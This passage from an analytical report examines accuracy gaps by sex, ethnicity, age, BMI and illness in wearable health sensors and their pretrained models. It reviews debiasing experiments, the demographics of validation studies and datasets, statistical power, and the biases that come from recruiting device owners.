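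Embeddings also contain a lot of information about the wearer's body. From SensorFM's embedding, a simple head can estimate age with a correlation of 0.92 and BMI with one of 0.81. This information could help with problems like the calorie formula's, where the same heart rate reflects different calorie use in different bodies. But it could also let a head predict a group's average instead of estimating for the individual, as the step-forecasting model did when it predicted low activity for everyone with diabetes.

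Google had AI agents design many of SensorFM's heads. Over more than 30,000 experiments, the agents wrote code, tested it and kept what scored best. Their heads beat the simple head on 28 of the 35 tasks. The score measured overall accuracy, so the search did not select for heads that were equally accurate for everyone. Adding the worst-served group's error to the score would be simple.

### Changing the ratio of women to men

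If a group has higher errors because it is scarce in the training data, balancing the data should help. Kataria and colleagues tested this for heart rate with four pretrained models. They fine-tuned each model on data in which women supplied 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, while keeping the total number the same. The training data came from either MIMIC, a set of hospital recordings, or BUT-PPG, a set of fingertip recordings made with phone cameras. They tested every version on equal amounts of data from women and men in MIMIC, BUT-PPG and DaLiA, a set of wrist recordings from daily life. Two of the six combinations of training and test data used the same dataset for both.

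Across four models with six combinations each, balanced training produced the lowest error in 5 of 24 cases and the smallest gap between the sexes in 7. Picking one of the three ratios at random would be expected to achieve each result in 8 cases. For individual models, balanced training produced the lowest error in zero to three of the six combinations and the smallest gap in one to three.

The table shows why balance made so little difference for MOMENT-PPG, one of the two models pretrained on pulse recordings. Each figure is the mean absolute error for women minus that for men, in beats per minute, so a positive figure means the model was less accurate for women.

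| Trained on | Tested on | 20% women | 50% women | 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | MIMIC | −0.34 | −0.59 | −0.78 |
| MIMIC | BUT-PPG | −1.77 | −2.02 | −1.77 |
| MIMIC | DaLiA | +3.23 | +3.11 | +2.80 |
| BUT-PPG | BUT-PPG | −1.91 | −1.64 | −1.43 |
| BUT-PPG | MIMIC | −0.55 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| BUT-PPG | DaLiA | +3.42 | +3.23 | +3.23 |

Quadrupling the share of women in the fine-tuning data never changed the gap in error between women and men by more than half a beat per minute, but switching the test set from BUT-PPG to DaLiA changed it by about 5 beats per minute and reversed its direction. All four models were less accurate for women on DaLiA, whatever the share of women in the fine-tuning data, and mostly more accurate for women on the other two test sets. A shortage of women in that data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. DaLiA has only 15 participants, so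 a few women with unusually difficult recordings could explain the reversal.

Kataria and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning. For each test recording, they found the labelled recordings with the most similar embeddings and estimated the heart rate from those. On DaLiA, all four models again had larger errors for women, so fine-tuning did not create that gap. It could come from the pretraining or from the recordings.

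A model can have a small gap between women and men because it is inaccurate for both. When GPT-PPG, the other model pretrained on pulse recordings, was trained on MIMIC and tested on BUT-PPG, its gap was only about 0.4 beats per minute, but its average error was about 41. Averaged over all the tests, Chronos-2, which was pretrained on general data, had the lowest error (7.2) and the smallest gap (1.7). GPT-PPG had the highest error (24.3) and the largest gap (4.4), even though it was pretrained on more than 100 million pulse recordings.

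The published table leaves out confidence intervals, so differences of a few tenths of a beat between ratios may be noise. The experiment also changed only the fine-tuning data, so it can't show what would happen if the pretraining data contained more women.

### Three methods for reducing the gap

Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, tried to reduce the gap between the sexes while fine-tuning GPT-PPG on the same three datasets. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three alternatives:

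- Inverse-frequency weighting makes the model learn more often from the smaller group. Each recording has a weight of 1 ÷ (2 × its group's share of the data). In MIMIC, where 62% of the recordings came from women, this gives men a weight of 1.33 and women 0.80.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the larger error.
- Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess a person's sex from the main model's internal representation, and trains the main model to keep that network uncertain.

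The table gives the mean absolute error followed by the gap between the sexes, both in beats per minute. The gap here ignores direction.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary | Inverse-frequency | GroupDRO | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT-PPG | 19.2 / 2.36 | 13.4 / 1.30 | 15.5 / 0.68 | 14.5 / 0.70 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 24.7 / 0.80 | 22.7 / 1.06 | 22.5 / 1.20 | 22.7 / 1.16 |
| BUT-PPG → DaLiA | 17.6 / 6.99 | 17.7 / 6.86 | 18.2 / 7.12 | 19.5 / 7.15 |
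| BUT-PPG → MIMIC | 24.7 / 0.85 | 24.6 / 0.86 | 20.1 / 1.90 | 24.9 / 0.89 |
| MIMIC → BUT-PPG | 18.7 / 4.93 | 29.6 / 3.76 | 37.0 / 2.03 | 27.2 / 4.85 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 35.0 / 6.75 | 25.2 / 7.59 | 42.2 / 7.33 | 36.5 / 8.01 |

In Panchumarthi and colleagues' results, the gap was smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning in 7 of the 18 comparisons and larger in 11. These results don't support their claim that the methods consistently reduced the gap. BUT-PPG was the only test set on which all three methods reduced it.

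Some of the reductions in the gap came with larger errors for everyone. When the model was trained on MIMIC and tested on BUT-PPG, GroupDRO cut the gap from 4.93 to 2.03, but the error rose from 16 to 36 beats per minute in men and from 21 to 38 in women. Petersen and colleagues warn against this "leveling down." When the model was trained on BUT-PPG and tested on MIMIC, GroupDRO reduced the error by about 5 beats per minute in men and 4 in women, but the gap more than doubled. In both cases, choosing the model with the smaller gap would have meant larger errors for both men and women.

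Inverse-frequency weighting appeared to help most when the model was trained on DaLiA and tested on BUT-PPG, where the error fell by almost 6 beats per minute, but most of that improvement may be chance variation between training runs. Women supplied 54% of the DaLiA recordings, so the weights were 0.92 for women and 1.09 for men, and such a small adjustment is unlikely to have had such a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for ordinary fine-tuning was also wide, from 12.6 to 25.9.

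*FairTune* reports that fine-tuning cut heart rate errors by 74% to 80%, but this main accuracy claim is weaker than it sounds because the baseline was a pretrained model that had not been adapted to measure heart rate. The baseline's errors were 78 to 94 beats per minute, about what a device would get by always displaying zero.

Even after fine-tuning, the model may have learned little more than a typical heart rate. The middle half of heart rates in DaLiA spanned 36.8 beats per minute for men and 23.5 for women. If heart rates follow a bell curve, always guessing the middle value gives an average error of about 0.59 times that span:

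men: 0.59 × 36.8 = 22 beats per minute

women: 0.59 × 23.5 = 14 beats per minute

On DaLiA, the model trained on BUT-PPG had an error of 21.4 for men and 14.4 for women. This gap of 7 could exist only because the men's heart rates varied more, which would explain why none of the methods changed it much. One possible reason for the large errors is that Panchumarthi and colleagues cut the recordings into one-second pieces. Each piece contains only one or two heartbeats, so the time between beats is hard to measure.

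This gap is also the reverse of the one in the training-ratio experiment, where GPT-PPG was much less accurate for women on DaLiA. Both studies used DaLiA and versions of the same pretrained model, and their teams overlapped. How researchers prepare the recordings can evidently determine which sex appears to get worse readings, at least with so few participants.

The methods worked better in some tests where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Within DaLiA, inverse-frequency weighting reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.30 without increasing the overall error of 4.3. Within BUT-PPG, GroupDRO reduced it from 3.15 to 0.18, but mostly by raising women's error from 8.4 to 10.8.

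Increasing the model's size from 19 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) also had no consistent effect on fairness, narrowing the gap in three of the six transfers and widening it in the other three.

### Apple's model by ethnicity, sex and age

*Beyond Sensor Data* scores its detectors with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One task was to recognise the weeks around a respiratory infection, such as a cold, flu or COVID-19. The table compares the pretrained model with a simple baseline that used the averages and variation of the same 27 measurements, plus age, sex and BMI. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

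| Group | Simple baseline | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.628 (0.621–0.634) | 0.749 (0.743–0.756) |
| Asian | 0.567 (0.533–0.604) | 0.766 (0.743–0.790) |
| Hispanic | 0.572 (0.552–0.597) | 0.677 (0.658–0.696) |
| Black | 0.629 (0.603–0.657) | 0.645 (0.616–0.675) |
| Men | 0.627 (0.619–0.635) | 0.759 (0.753–0.766) |
| Women | 0.630 (0.621–0.638) | 0.725 (0.716–0.733) |

The baseline was equally accurate for Black and White participants. Pretraining raised the score by 0.12 for White participants and by less than 0.02 for Black participants, which created a gap of 0.10. It also created a gap between men and women, though a smaller one. Combining the model with another that Apple had pretrained on pulse recordings raised the score for White participants to 0.762 but left it at 0.633 for Black participants.

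Scarcity in the pretraining data may contribute to the difference between groups, but it doesn't seem to fully explain it. Of the participants, 79% were White, 7% were Asian and 6% were Black, yet the score rose most for Asian participants. The paper does not explain the difference, which could also involve how reliably people reported their infections, since the labels came from surveys.

The interval for Black participants is also too narrow. The test data contained about 290 infection weeks from this group, but each infection could supply about five, so there may have been far fewer independent cases, perhaps around 60. The repeated recordings in the FibriCheck test had the same problem. A gap of 0.10 is still probably too large to be chance alone.

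For pregnancy, the same problem makes the subgroup results almost impossible to interpret. The pretrained model scored 0.879 for White participants, 0.764 for Black participants and 0.566 for Asian participants, and the last score is little better than guessing. The data covered about 120 pregnancy weeks for Asian participants and about 50 for Black participants. One pregnancy can supply more than 40 weeks, so the data could come from as few as three Asian women and two Black women. The interval for Asian participants (0.506 to 0.628) is about as narrow as it would be if every week came from a different woman.

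Sometimes the intervals for two groups overlap, and it is tempting to conclude that the model is equally accurate for both. For heart failure, the score was 0.830 for men (0.790 to 0.864) and 0.802 for women (0.758 to 0.842). The useful quantity is the interval for the difference. The two margins of error are about 0.037 and 0.042, and for separate groups they combine as

√(0.037² + 0.042²) = 0.056

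The difference is therefore 0.028 ± 0.056. The model could be slightly better for women, or better for men by as much as 0.08. Two groups' intervals can also overlap when the difference between them is statistically significant. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.85, each with a margin of 0.03, have overlapping intervals, but the difference is 0.05 ± 0.042, which excludes zero. To show that accuracy is nearly equal for two groups, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction.

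The model's overall score for heart failure was 0.858, but it scored lower within every age group: 0.618 for people aged 33 or under, 0.763 for those aged 34 to 46 and 0.815 for older people. This is because heart failure is more common in older people. A model that simply ranks older people above younger ones will get many comparisons right across the whole sample, but this doesn't help it distinguish between two 30-year-olds. The youngest group's score is also very uncertain, since only about 29 people in that group had heart failure.

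### Body composition and illness are mostly untested

Apple did not compare its model's accuracy by BMI or existing illness, although it had the data. A quarter of the participants had a BMI above 31.6, and the test set included about 4,100 people with sleep apnoea and 1,800 with diabetes. Apple could still compare infection detection in people with and without these conditions. People who take beta blockers would be another useful group, because the drugs could hide the rise in heart rate that often comes with an infection.

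SensorFM predicts BMI, diabetes, hypertension and disability. Its AUROC was 0.763 for a diabetes diagnosis, 0.786 for hypertension and 0.753 for disability. These figures measure how well the model identifies people with each condition, not whether its other predictions, such as depression or insulin resistance, are as accurate for those people as for everyone else. The paper reports accuracy on each task for all participants combined and says that future evaluation will need validation in specific subgroups.

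Some of these comparisons would be possible with the existing labels. The labelled data included 6,062 people with a BMI of 30 or more and nearly 1,000 who reported a disability. But the study that supplied the disability labels excluded people whose health severely restricted their movement, so a comparison by disability would miss the people whose data probably differ most. Comparing accuracy by skin tone would be harder, because the closest attribute Google lists is ethnicity. Google recorded ethnicity only for the labelled participants, 4% of whom were Black.

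Google is testing SensorFM as a source of information for an AI health assistant. This could also make unequal accuracy hard for users to notice, because a wrong prediction might read just as convincingly as a correct one. Four doctors rated health summaries for 31 people without knowing how the assistant had produced them. They rated summaries based on the model's predictions about as highly as summaries based on the available true results. This is encouraging about average quality, but 31 people are far too few to show whether the summaries were worse for one group.

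The developers of HiMAE, another pretrained model for wearable signals, had no demographic data, so they could not compare groups even by sex. The two heart rate studies recorded sex but did not compare people by skin tone, BMI or illness. Panchumarthi and colleagues say they chose sex because all three datasets recorded it.

In 2024, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues reported that self-supervised learning, the kind of label-free training used in pretraining, can make models fairer. Disability was one of the attributes they examined. Their study predates SensorFM and Apple's behavioural model, so its result may not apply to those models.

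## Who is in the datasets and validation studies

The typical accuracy test of a consumer wearable enrols about 30 people. Most are young and healthy, and few if any have obesity or very dark skin. The public datasets that researchers use to build new models often contain little information about the people in them. This helps explain why much of the evidence on accuracy gaps comes from a handful of people, and why a finding of "no difference" is often weak evidence. Researchers can study thousands of people at once by recruiting those who already own a wearable, but owners tend to be richer and more active than non-owners.

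### Thirty people, mostly healthy

Schipper and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, searched three databases for tests of consumer wearables that measure the pulse with light. They found 186 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 8,786 participants. Of the 186 studies, 160 tested pulse rate, 25 blood oxygen and 7 blood pressure. The median sample was 30 people, and three-quarters of the studies had 49 or fewer.

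The participants were healthy in 74% of the studies. People with cardiovascular disease were excluded from 44%, and people with musculoskeletal injuries, diseases or disabilities from 25%. Excluding people with heart disease is sometimes reasonable, because many heart rate tests include vigorous exercise, which could harm them. But researchers could still test them sitting and walking. Including people with either kind of condition matters because an irregular pulse or a limp might make the device less accurate.

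Eight of the 186 studies excluded people because of their weight. None excluded anyone because of skin tone, yet the median share of participants was 0% for both Fitzpatrick type V and type VI skin. One likely reason is where researchers recruit. Twenty-six studies recruited only from a university or research group, and none of the 186 took place in Africa. The search covered only papers in English, so it may have missed some studies from Africa, Asia and South America.

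BMI appeared in 54% of the papers and Fitzpatrick skin type in 19%. Only 19 studies, with 876 participants, gave enough detail to estimate the share of people with each skin type. Researchers who record skin tone are probably more interested in it than other researchers, so dark skin may be even rarer in the other 167 studies.

### Why the median is zero but the total is not

Older people and people with obesity seem almost absent from a typical study but fairly common among all participants combined.

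| Group | Median share in a study | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 20% |
| BMI of 30 or more | 0% | 14% |
| BMI under 18.5 | 3% | 7% |

The median for older people includes only studies that did not exclude them, so in at least half of those studies the estimated share of older participants was zero.

The two columns differ because a few large studies can supply most of the people in a group. Suppose nine studies each test 30 students, and a tenth tests 200 heart patients, half of them over 65. People over 65 make up 100 of the 470 participants, or 21%, but their median share across the ten studies is zero.

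The 49 studies of patients averaged about 100 people each, compared with about 28 in the other studies, so they supplied more than half of all participants. They also included an estimated 1,247 of the 1,290 older adults and 364 of the 473 people with obesity. The other studies that reported enough about age had only about 43 older adults in total. If a device is less accurate in the older participants, these data can't show whether age or illness is the cause.

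All these shares are estimates, because most papers give only the average and standard deviation of age or BMI. Schipper and colleagues assumed a bell curve and calculated how much of it lay above each cut-off. They counted any result smaller than one person as zero. They think this method probably overstates the share of older people and people with obesity, because the real distributions are likely to have a long upper tail.

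Estimating the number of people with obesity from a bell curve can produce an undercount when the cut-off is far above the average. Suppose 28 people in a study have an average BMI of 22.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and two more have a BMI of 33. The average for all 30 is 23.2 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. A bell curve with those values puts only 2% of people above 30, which is less than one person in a sample of 30, so the method would count no one with obesity when there were two. Some studies with an estimate of zero may therefore have included one or two people with obesity, but this hardly changes the conclusion, since one or two people can't reveal an accuracy gap.

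### Public datasets and published models

Validation studies test finished devices, but researchers building new models often use recordings that others have collected and shared. PhysioNet, one of the largest open collections of such recordings, includes the MIMIC hospital data that several of the heart rate experiments used. In *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets*, Jiang, Ashar and colleagues (2024) examined all 175 PhysioNet datasets that involved people, and checked the original paper when PhysioNet did not describe the participants.

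Only 12 datasets (6.9%) reported all of age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity, and 25 reported none of these. About 80% reported age and a similar share reported sex or gender, but only 13% reported race and 8% ethnicity. Even among datasets from the United States, only 19% reported race. Smaller datasets often reuse recordings from a larger one, so they also lack any details missing from the original.

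Participants' ages followed much the same pattern as in the validation studies. In 43 datasets the average age was between 24 and 36, and most of these covered healthy people. In another 23 it was between 60 and 70, and about half of those focused on illness or hospital care. Jiang and colleagues found only two datasets of healthy older people. If a developer combined these recordings, most of the young people would be healthy and many of the older people would be ill, so the resulting model could easily misclassify signs of age as signs of disease. As in the validation studies, no dataset came from Africa.

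Yfantidou and colleagues examined whether researchers compare a model's performance across groups of people. They searched one leading journal on mobile and wearable computing for papers from 2018 to 2025 that mentioned both machine learning and words such as "fair", "bias" or "equal". Of the 957 papers they found, 89 (9%) compared performance across at least one personal attribute.

The 9% is a share of the 957 papers the search retrieved, many of which had nothing to do with fairness because "bias" and "equal" have other technical meanings. The 89 papers that qualified are about 5% of everything the journal published in those years, but some of its papers don't test a model on people at all. The search seems to have missed few qualifying papers. When the team read all 56 papers in one issue, they found seven that qualified, and the search had retrieved every one. In five other conferences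 and journals from 2022, 12 of 514 papers qualified.

A paper could qualify by comparing people by country, language or marital status, so even fewer must have compared people with and without an illness. Three-quarters of the 89 papers did not report trying to reduce unequal performance.

### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. For two groups of equal size,

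people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Suppose a watch's mean absolute error is 3 beats per minute higher in people with obesity, and individuals' errors vary with a standard deviation of 5. The study then needs

2 × 7.84 × (5 ÷ 3)² = 43.6

or 44 people per group. Each group alone is larger than the typical validation study. With 15 people per group, the study would have only about a 38% chance of detecting the gap. If three of its 30 participants had obesity, the chance would be about 17%.

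The total rises quickly when one group is scarce, the gap is smaller or the question involves two attributes at once. The standard deviation is 5 throughout the table.

| What the study is trying to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A gap of 3 between two equal groups | 88 (44 in each) |
| A gap of 3, when one group is 10% of the sample | 242 (24 and 218) |
| A gap of 3, when one group is 2% of the sample | 1,111 (22 and 1,089) |
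| A gap of 1.5 between two equal groups | 350 (175 in each) |
| Whether the skin-tone gap is 3 larger in people with obesity | 352 (88 in each of four groups) |

Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it makes the estimate of that person's average error more precise but does not show how much errors differ between people.

Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 15 people per group, a difference has to be at least 3.6 beats per minute to be statistically significant, and with groups of 3 and 27, it has to be about 6. If the true gap is 3 beats per minute, studies this small can report a significant result only when chance makes the gap look larger. Journals may be more willing to publish significant results, so the published gaps could be too large on average even though most small studies find no significant gap.

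Combining studies would solve much of this problem, since the 160 pulse-rate studies had more than 6,000 participants between them, but papers would need to report each participant's error alongside their BMI and skin tone. A paper that gives only the average error and average BMI of 30 people can't contribute to a comparison by BMI. The combined analysis would also have to allow for differences between devices, since the 186 studies tested 129 models.

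### Who owns a wearable

The cheapest way to recruit thousands of people is to ask those who already own a device to share their data, an approach called "bring your own device". This leaves out most of the US population, since estimates of wearable ownership there range from 20% to 45%.

All of Us, a US government research programme that aims to collect health data from at least a million people, first gathered Fitbit data by inviting owners to share their records. In 2021 it also started giving free Fitbits to selected participants. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups.

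| | Brought their own Fitbit | Received a free Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77% | 55% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9% | 23% |
| College degree | 69% | 56% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18% | 34% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 8% | 16% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

Owners took more steps than non-owners in every age group, so their difference in age does not explain the difference in steps. Among people aged 55 to 64, the median was 7,140 steps for owners and 5,480 for non-owners.

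Some of the contrast comes from how All of Us chose who would get the free devices. It offered them to people from communities underrepresented in medical research, including African American, Asian and Hispanic people. Comparing owners with this group, as the table does, probably exaggerates how much owners differ from the general public.

Two other analyses of All of Us data found smaller differences. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* compared people by where they lived. The typical household income was $65,999 in the areas where people with Fitbit records lived and $64,848 in the areas where the others lived. But each area covers all the addresses whose postcodes start with the same three digits, so it contains both rich and poor households. The analysis also counted 52,860 people as owners, far more than brought their own device. Many of them had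 probably received a free one, which would hide much of the effect of ownership.

*11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* compared people who shared Fitbit data with a broader group who had shared their medical records. The Fitbit group included fewer Black and Hispanic people but did not differ in age or BMI. It combined Fitbit owners with people who had received free devices.

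The evidence that owners are richer and more educated is stronger than the evidence that they are healthier. Less difficulty walking and higher step counts suggest better health, but owning a Fitbit may also encourage people to walk more, and neither comparison adjusted for income.

A dataset can include many people with an illness and still misrepresent them. People with severe arthritis who buy fitness trackers may well be more active than most people with the condition. A model trained on data from these buyers would learn how arthritis appears in more active patients, and testing it on other buyers would not reveal the problem.

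### Who keeps wearing it

Free devices bring in people who would not have bought one, but only some of them wear the device enough to stay in the analysis. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* enrolled 172 patients, nearly all with incomes below $50,000. Only 82 of them (48%) had at least seven days with 20 or more hours of data, the minimum to count as a valid wearer.

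The valid wearers were younger than the others (average age 47 compared with 51) and less likely to be Hispanic (37% compared with 55%) or to speak Spanish (43% compared with 63%). Patients who did not wear the device enough had forgotten it, developed rashes or struggled with the technology. The two groups did not differ significantly in the symptoms they reported, so worse illness does not seem to have been the main reason for low wear.

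Minimum-wear rules are useful because someone who wears a watch for only three hours will seem to have walked very little that day. But a rule requiring 10 hours a day discards all the data from a person who wears the watch for nine. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* warns that such rules exclude more data from some populations than from others. One alternative is to keep every day's data and include wear time in the statistical model. This retains everyone, but usually assumes a simple relationship between wear time and activity. The same correction can't be right for both a person who takes the watch off to rest and one who takes it off to swim.

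### A representative sample

American Life in Realtime gives devices to a sample chosen to represent the US population. Evidation (2020), a digital health company, announced the project with the University of Southern California and the research organisation RAND. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported it with $1.2 million over four years.

With a sample like this, researchers can test directly whether recruitment affects accuracy. They can train one model on the representative sample and an identical one on All of Us data, then test both on new people from each source. A model trained on device owners could score very well on other owners because their data are more complete, and its developers would find a weakness only by testing it on everyone else. Researchers would also need to train both models on the same number of people, because the datasets differ in size, and report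 the results for each group. The announcement predates the data collection, so it has no results from such a test.

A representative sample is a poor way to study a rare condition, because few of the participants will have it. Schipper and colleagues point out that the right mix of participants depends on the aim. To estimate a device's average accuracy for the public, each group's share of the sample should match its share of the population. To find out whether accuracy differs between groups, the groups should be about the same size. People who are underweight make up a median of 3% of participants in validation studies, compared with 1.6% of the population, so they are adequately represented for estimating average accuracy. But they are very scarce for comparing groups, which would require a quarter of participants in each of four BMI categories.

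One study can estimate both a device's accuracy for the public and the gap in accuracy between groups if researchers recruit the same number of people from each group. They can estimate accuracy for the public by weighting each group's error by its share of the population. The study still has enough people from the group that is smaller in the population to measure the gap.

### Better reporting

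Describing the participants is the easiest improvement. Measuring BMI takes a scale and a tape measure, and recording skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale takes a minute or two, although that scale is a crude measure of pigment. The research network INTERLIVE and the US Consumer Technology Association each have guidelines for testing heart rate monitors that already recommend reporting sex, age, height, weight, BMI and skin tone. Schipper and colleagues want journals to endorse such guidelines and extend them to other measurements.

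The share of validation studies that reported Fitzpatrick skin type rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% (5 of 13) in 2025, but the share of participants with darker skin showed no clear trend.

Jiang and colleagues propose a standard template for shared datasets and a score from 0 to 4, with one point each for reporting age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity. Researchers could then see at a glance how well a dataset describes its participants. But a dataset could score 4 without including anything about weight, skin tone or illness, which are more likely to affect a sensor directly. A version for wearables should probably include BMI, measured skin tone and major diagnoses. *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets* (Penmetcha, Rambabu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to check open PPG datasets against STANDING Together, a broader set of recommendations for representative health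 data.

More detail about each person also makes it easier to identify them. A dataset that gives age, sex, ethnicity, BMI and a diagnosis might contain only one 84-year-old Asian woman with Parkinson's disease, and a neighbour who knew she had taken part could find her heart recordings. Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting everyone over 89 as a single age group. All of Us does not publish counts below 20, which protects people in small groups but makes it harder to see how small those groups are.

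It is safer to keep the detailed records in a secure system and publish only the results. All of Us already lets registered researchers work with its data this way. A researcher could calculate a model's error for people with and without a condition, then publish both figures with their uncertainty. This would work less well for small laboratories, which rarely have such a system.

### Recruiting to a quota

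Quotas could address the shortage directly by reserving places in watch tests for people with obesity, much as the FDA has proposed skin-tone quotas for oximeter tests. The main objection is cost. A study that needs 88 people instead of 30 has to run nearly three times as many test sessions, and recruiting from a small group adds more work. To enroll 44 people with a condition that affects 2% of the population, a study would have to screen about 2,200 people at random.

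Recruiting through clinics is much cheaper, but it repeats a problem from the validation studies, where nearly all the older participants were patients. People who attend a clinic for their weight may be sicker than most people with obesity. Recruiting the comparison group from the same clinic, or both groups through community organisations, would make the two groups more alike.

Quotas are probably easier to justify for testing than for training. Balanced training data did not reliably narrow the gap in heart rate accuracy between women and men, but measuring a gap requires enough people from both groups in the test. A company could therefore train on whatever data it has and spend its recruitment money on a balanced test.

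The reference measurement also has to be accurate for everyone. According to Schipper and colleagues, many of the blood oxygen studies compared the wearable with a finger oximeter, so recruiting more people with dark skin would not reveal an error that both devices share. Arterial blood samples would reveal it, but drawing them is more invasive and expensive.

### The difficulty with diagnoses

Illness is harder to record than weight or skin tone because many people have undiagnosed conditions. The predictive values discussed earlier are based on an estimate that about 29% of US adults eligible for Apple's hypertension alert have undiagnosed hypertension. If a study recruited its "healthy" group from adults eligible for the alert, about three in ten of that group would have hypertension.

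When a supposedly healthy comparison group includes people with the condition being studied, part of any accuracy gap is hidden. If hypertension adds 3 beats per minute to a watch's error, a comparison group in which 29% of people have hypertension will have about 0.9 beats per minute of extra error, and the measured gap will be only 2.1. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 87 people per group, instead of 44 for the full gap. Testing participants with a home blood pressure cuff would largely solve the problem for hypertension. Sleep apnoea is more expensive to rule out because each participant would need an overnight test.

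Researchers can use medical records instead of testing everyone. In All of Us, almost 26,000 people, or 44% of those with Fitbit data, have also shared their health records, physical measurements, genetic data and survey answers. That is enough people to compare accuracy across many conditions if researchers also had a reference measurement for each person. But records contain only what a doctor has found. Among the people who received free Fitbits, 43% had inadequate access to healthcare, compared with 33% of those who brought their own. The recipients' records are likely to miss more illnesses, so a comparison based on diagnoses would tend to understate gaps in accuracy most in the groups the free devices were meant to include.
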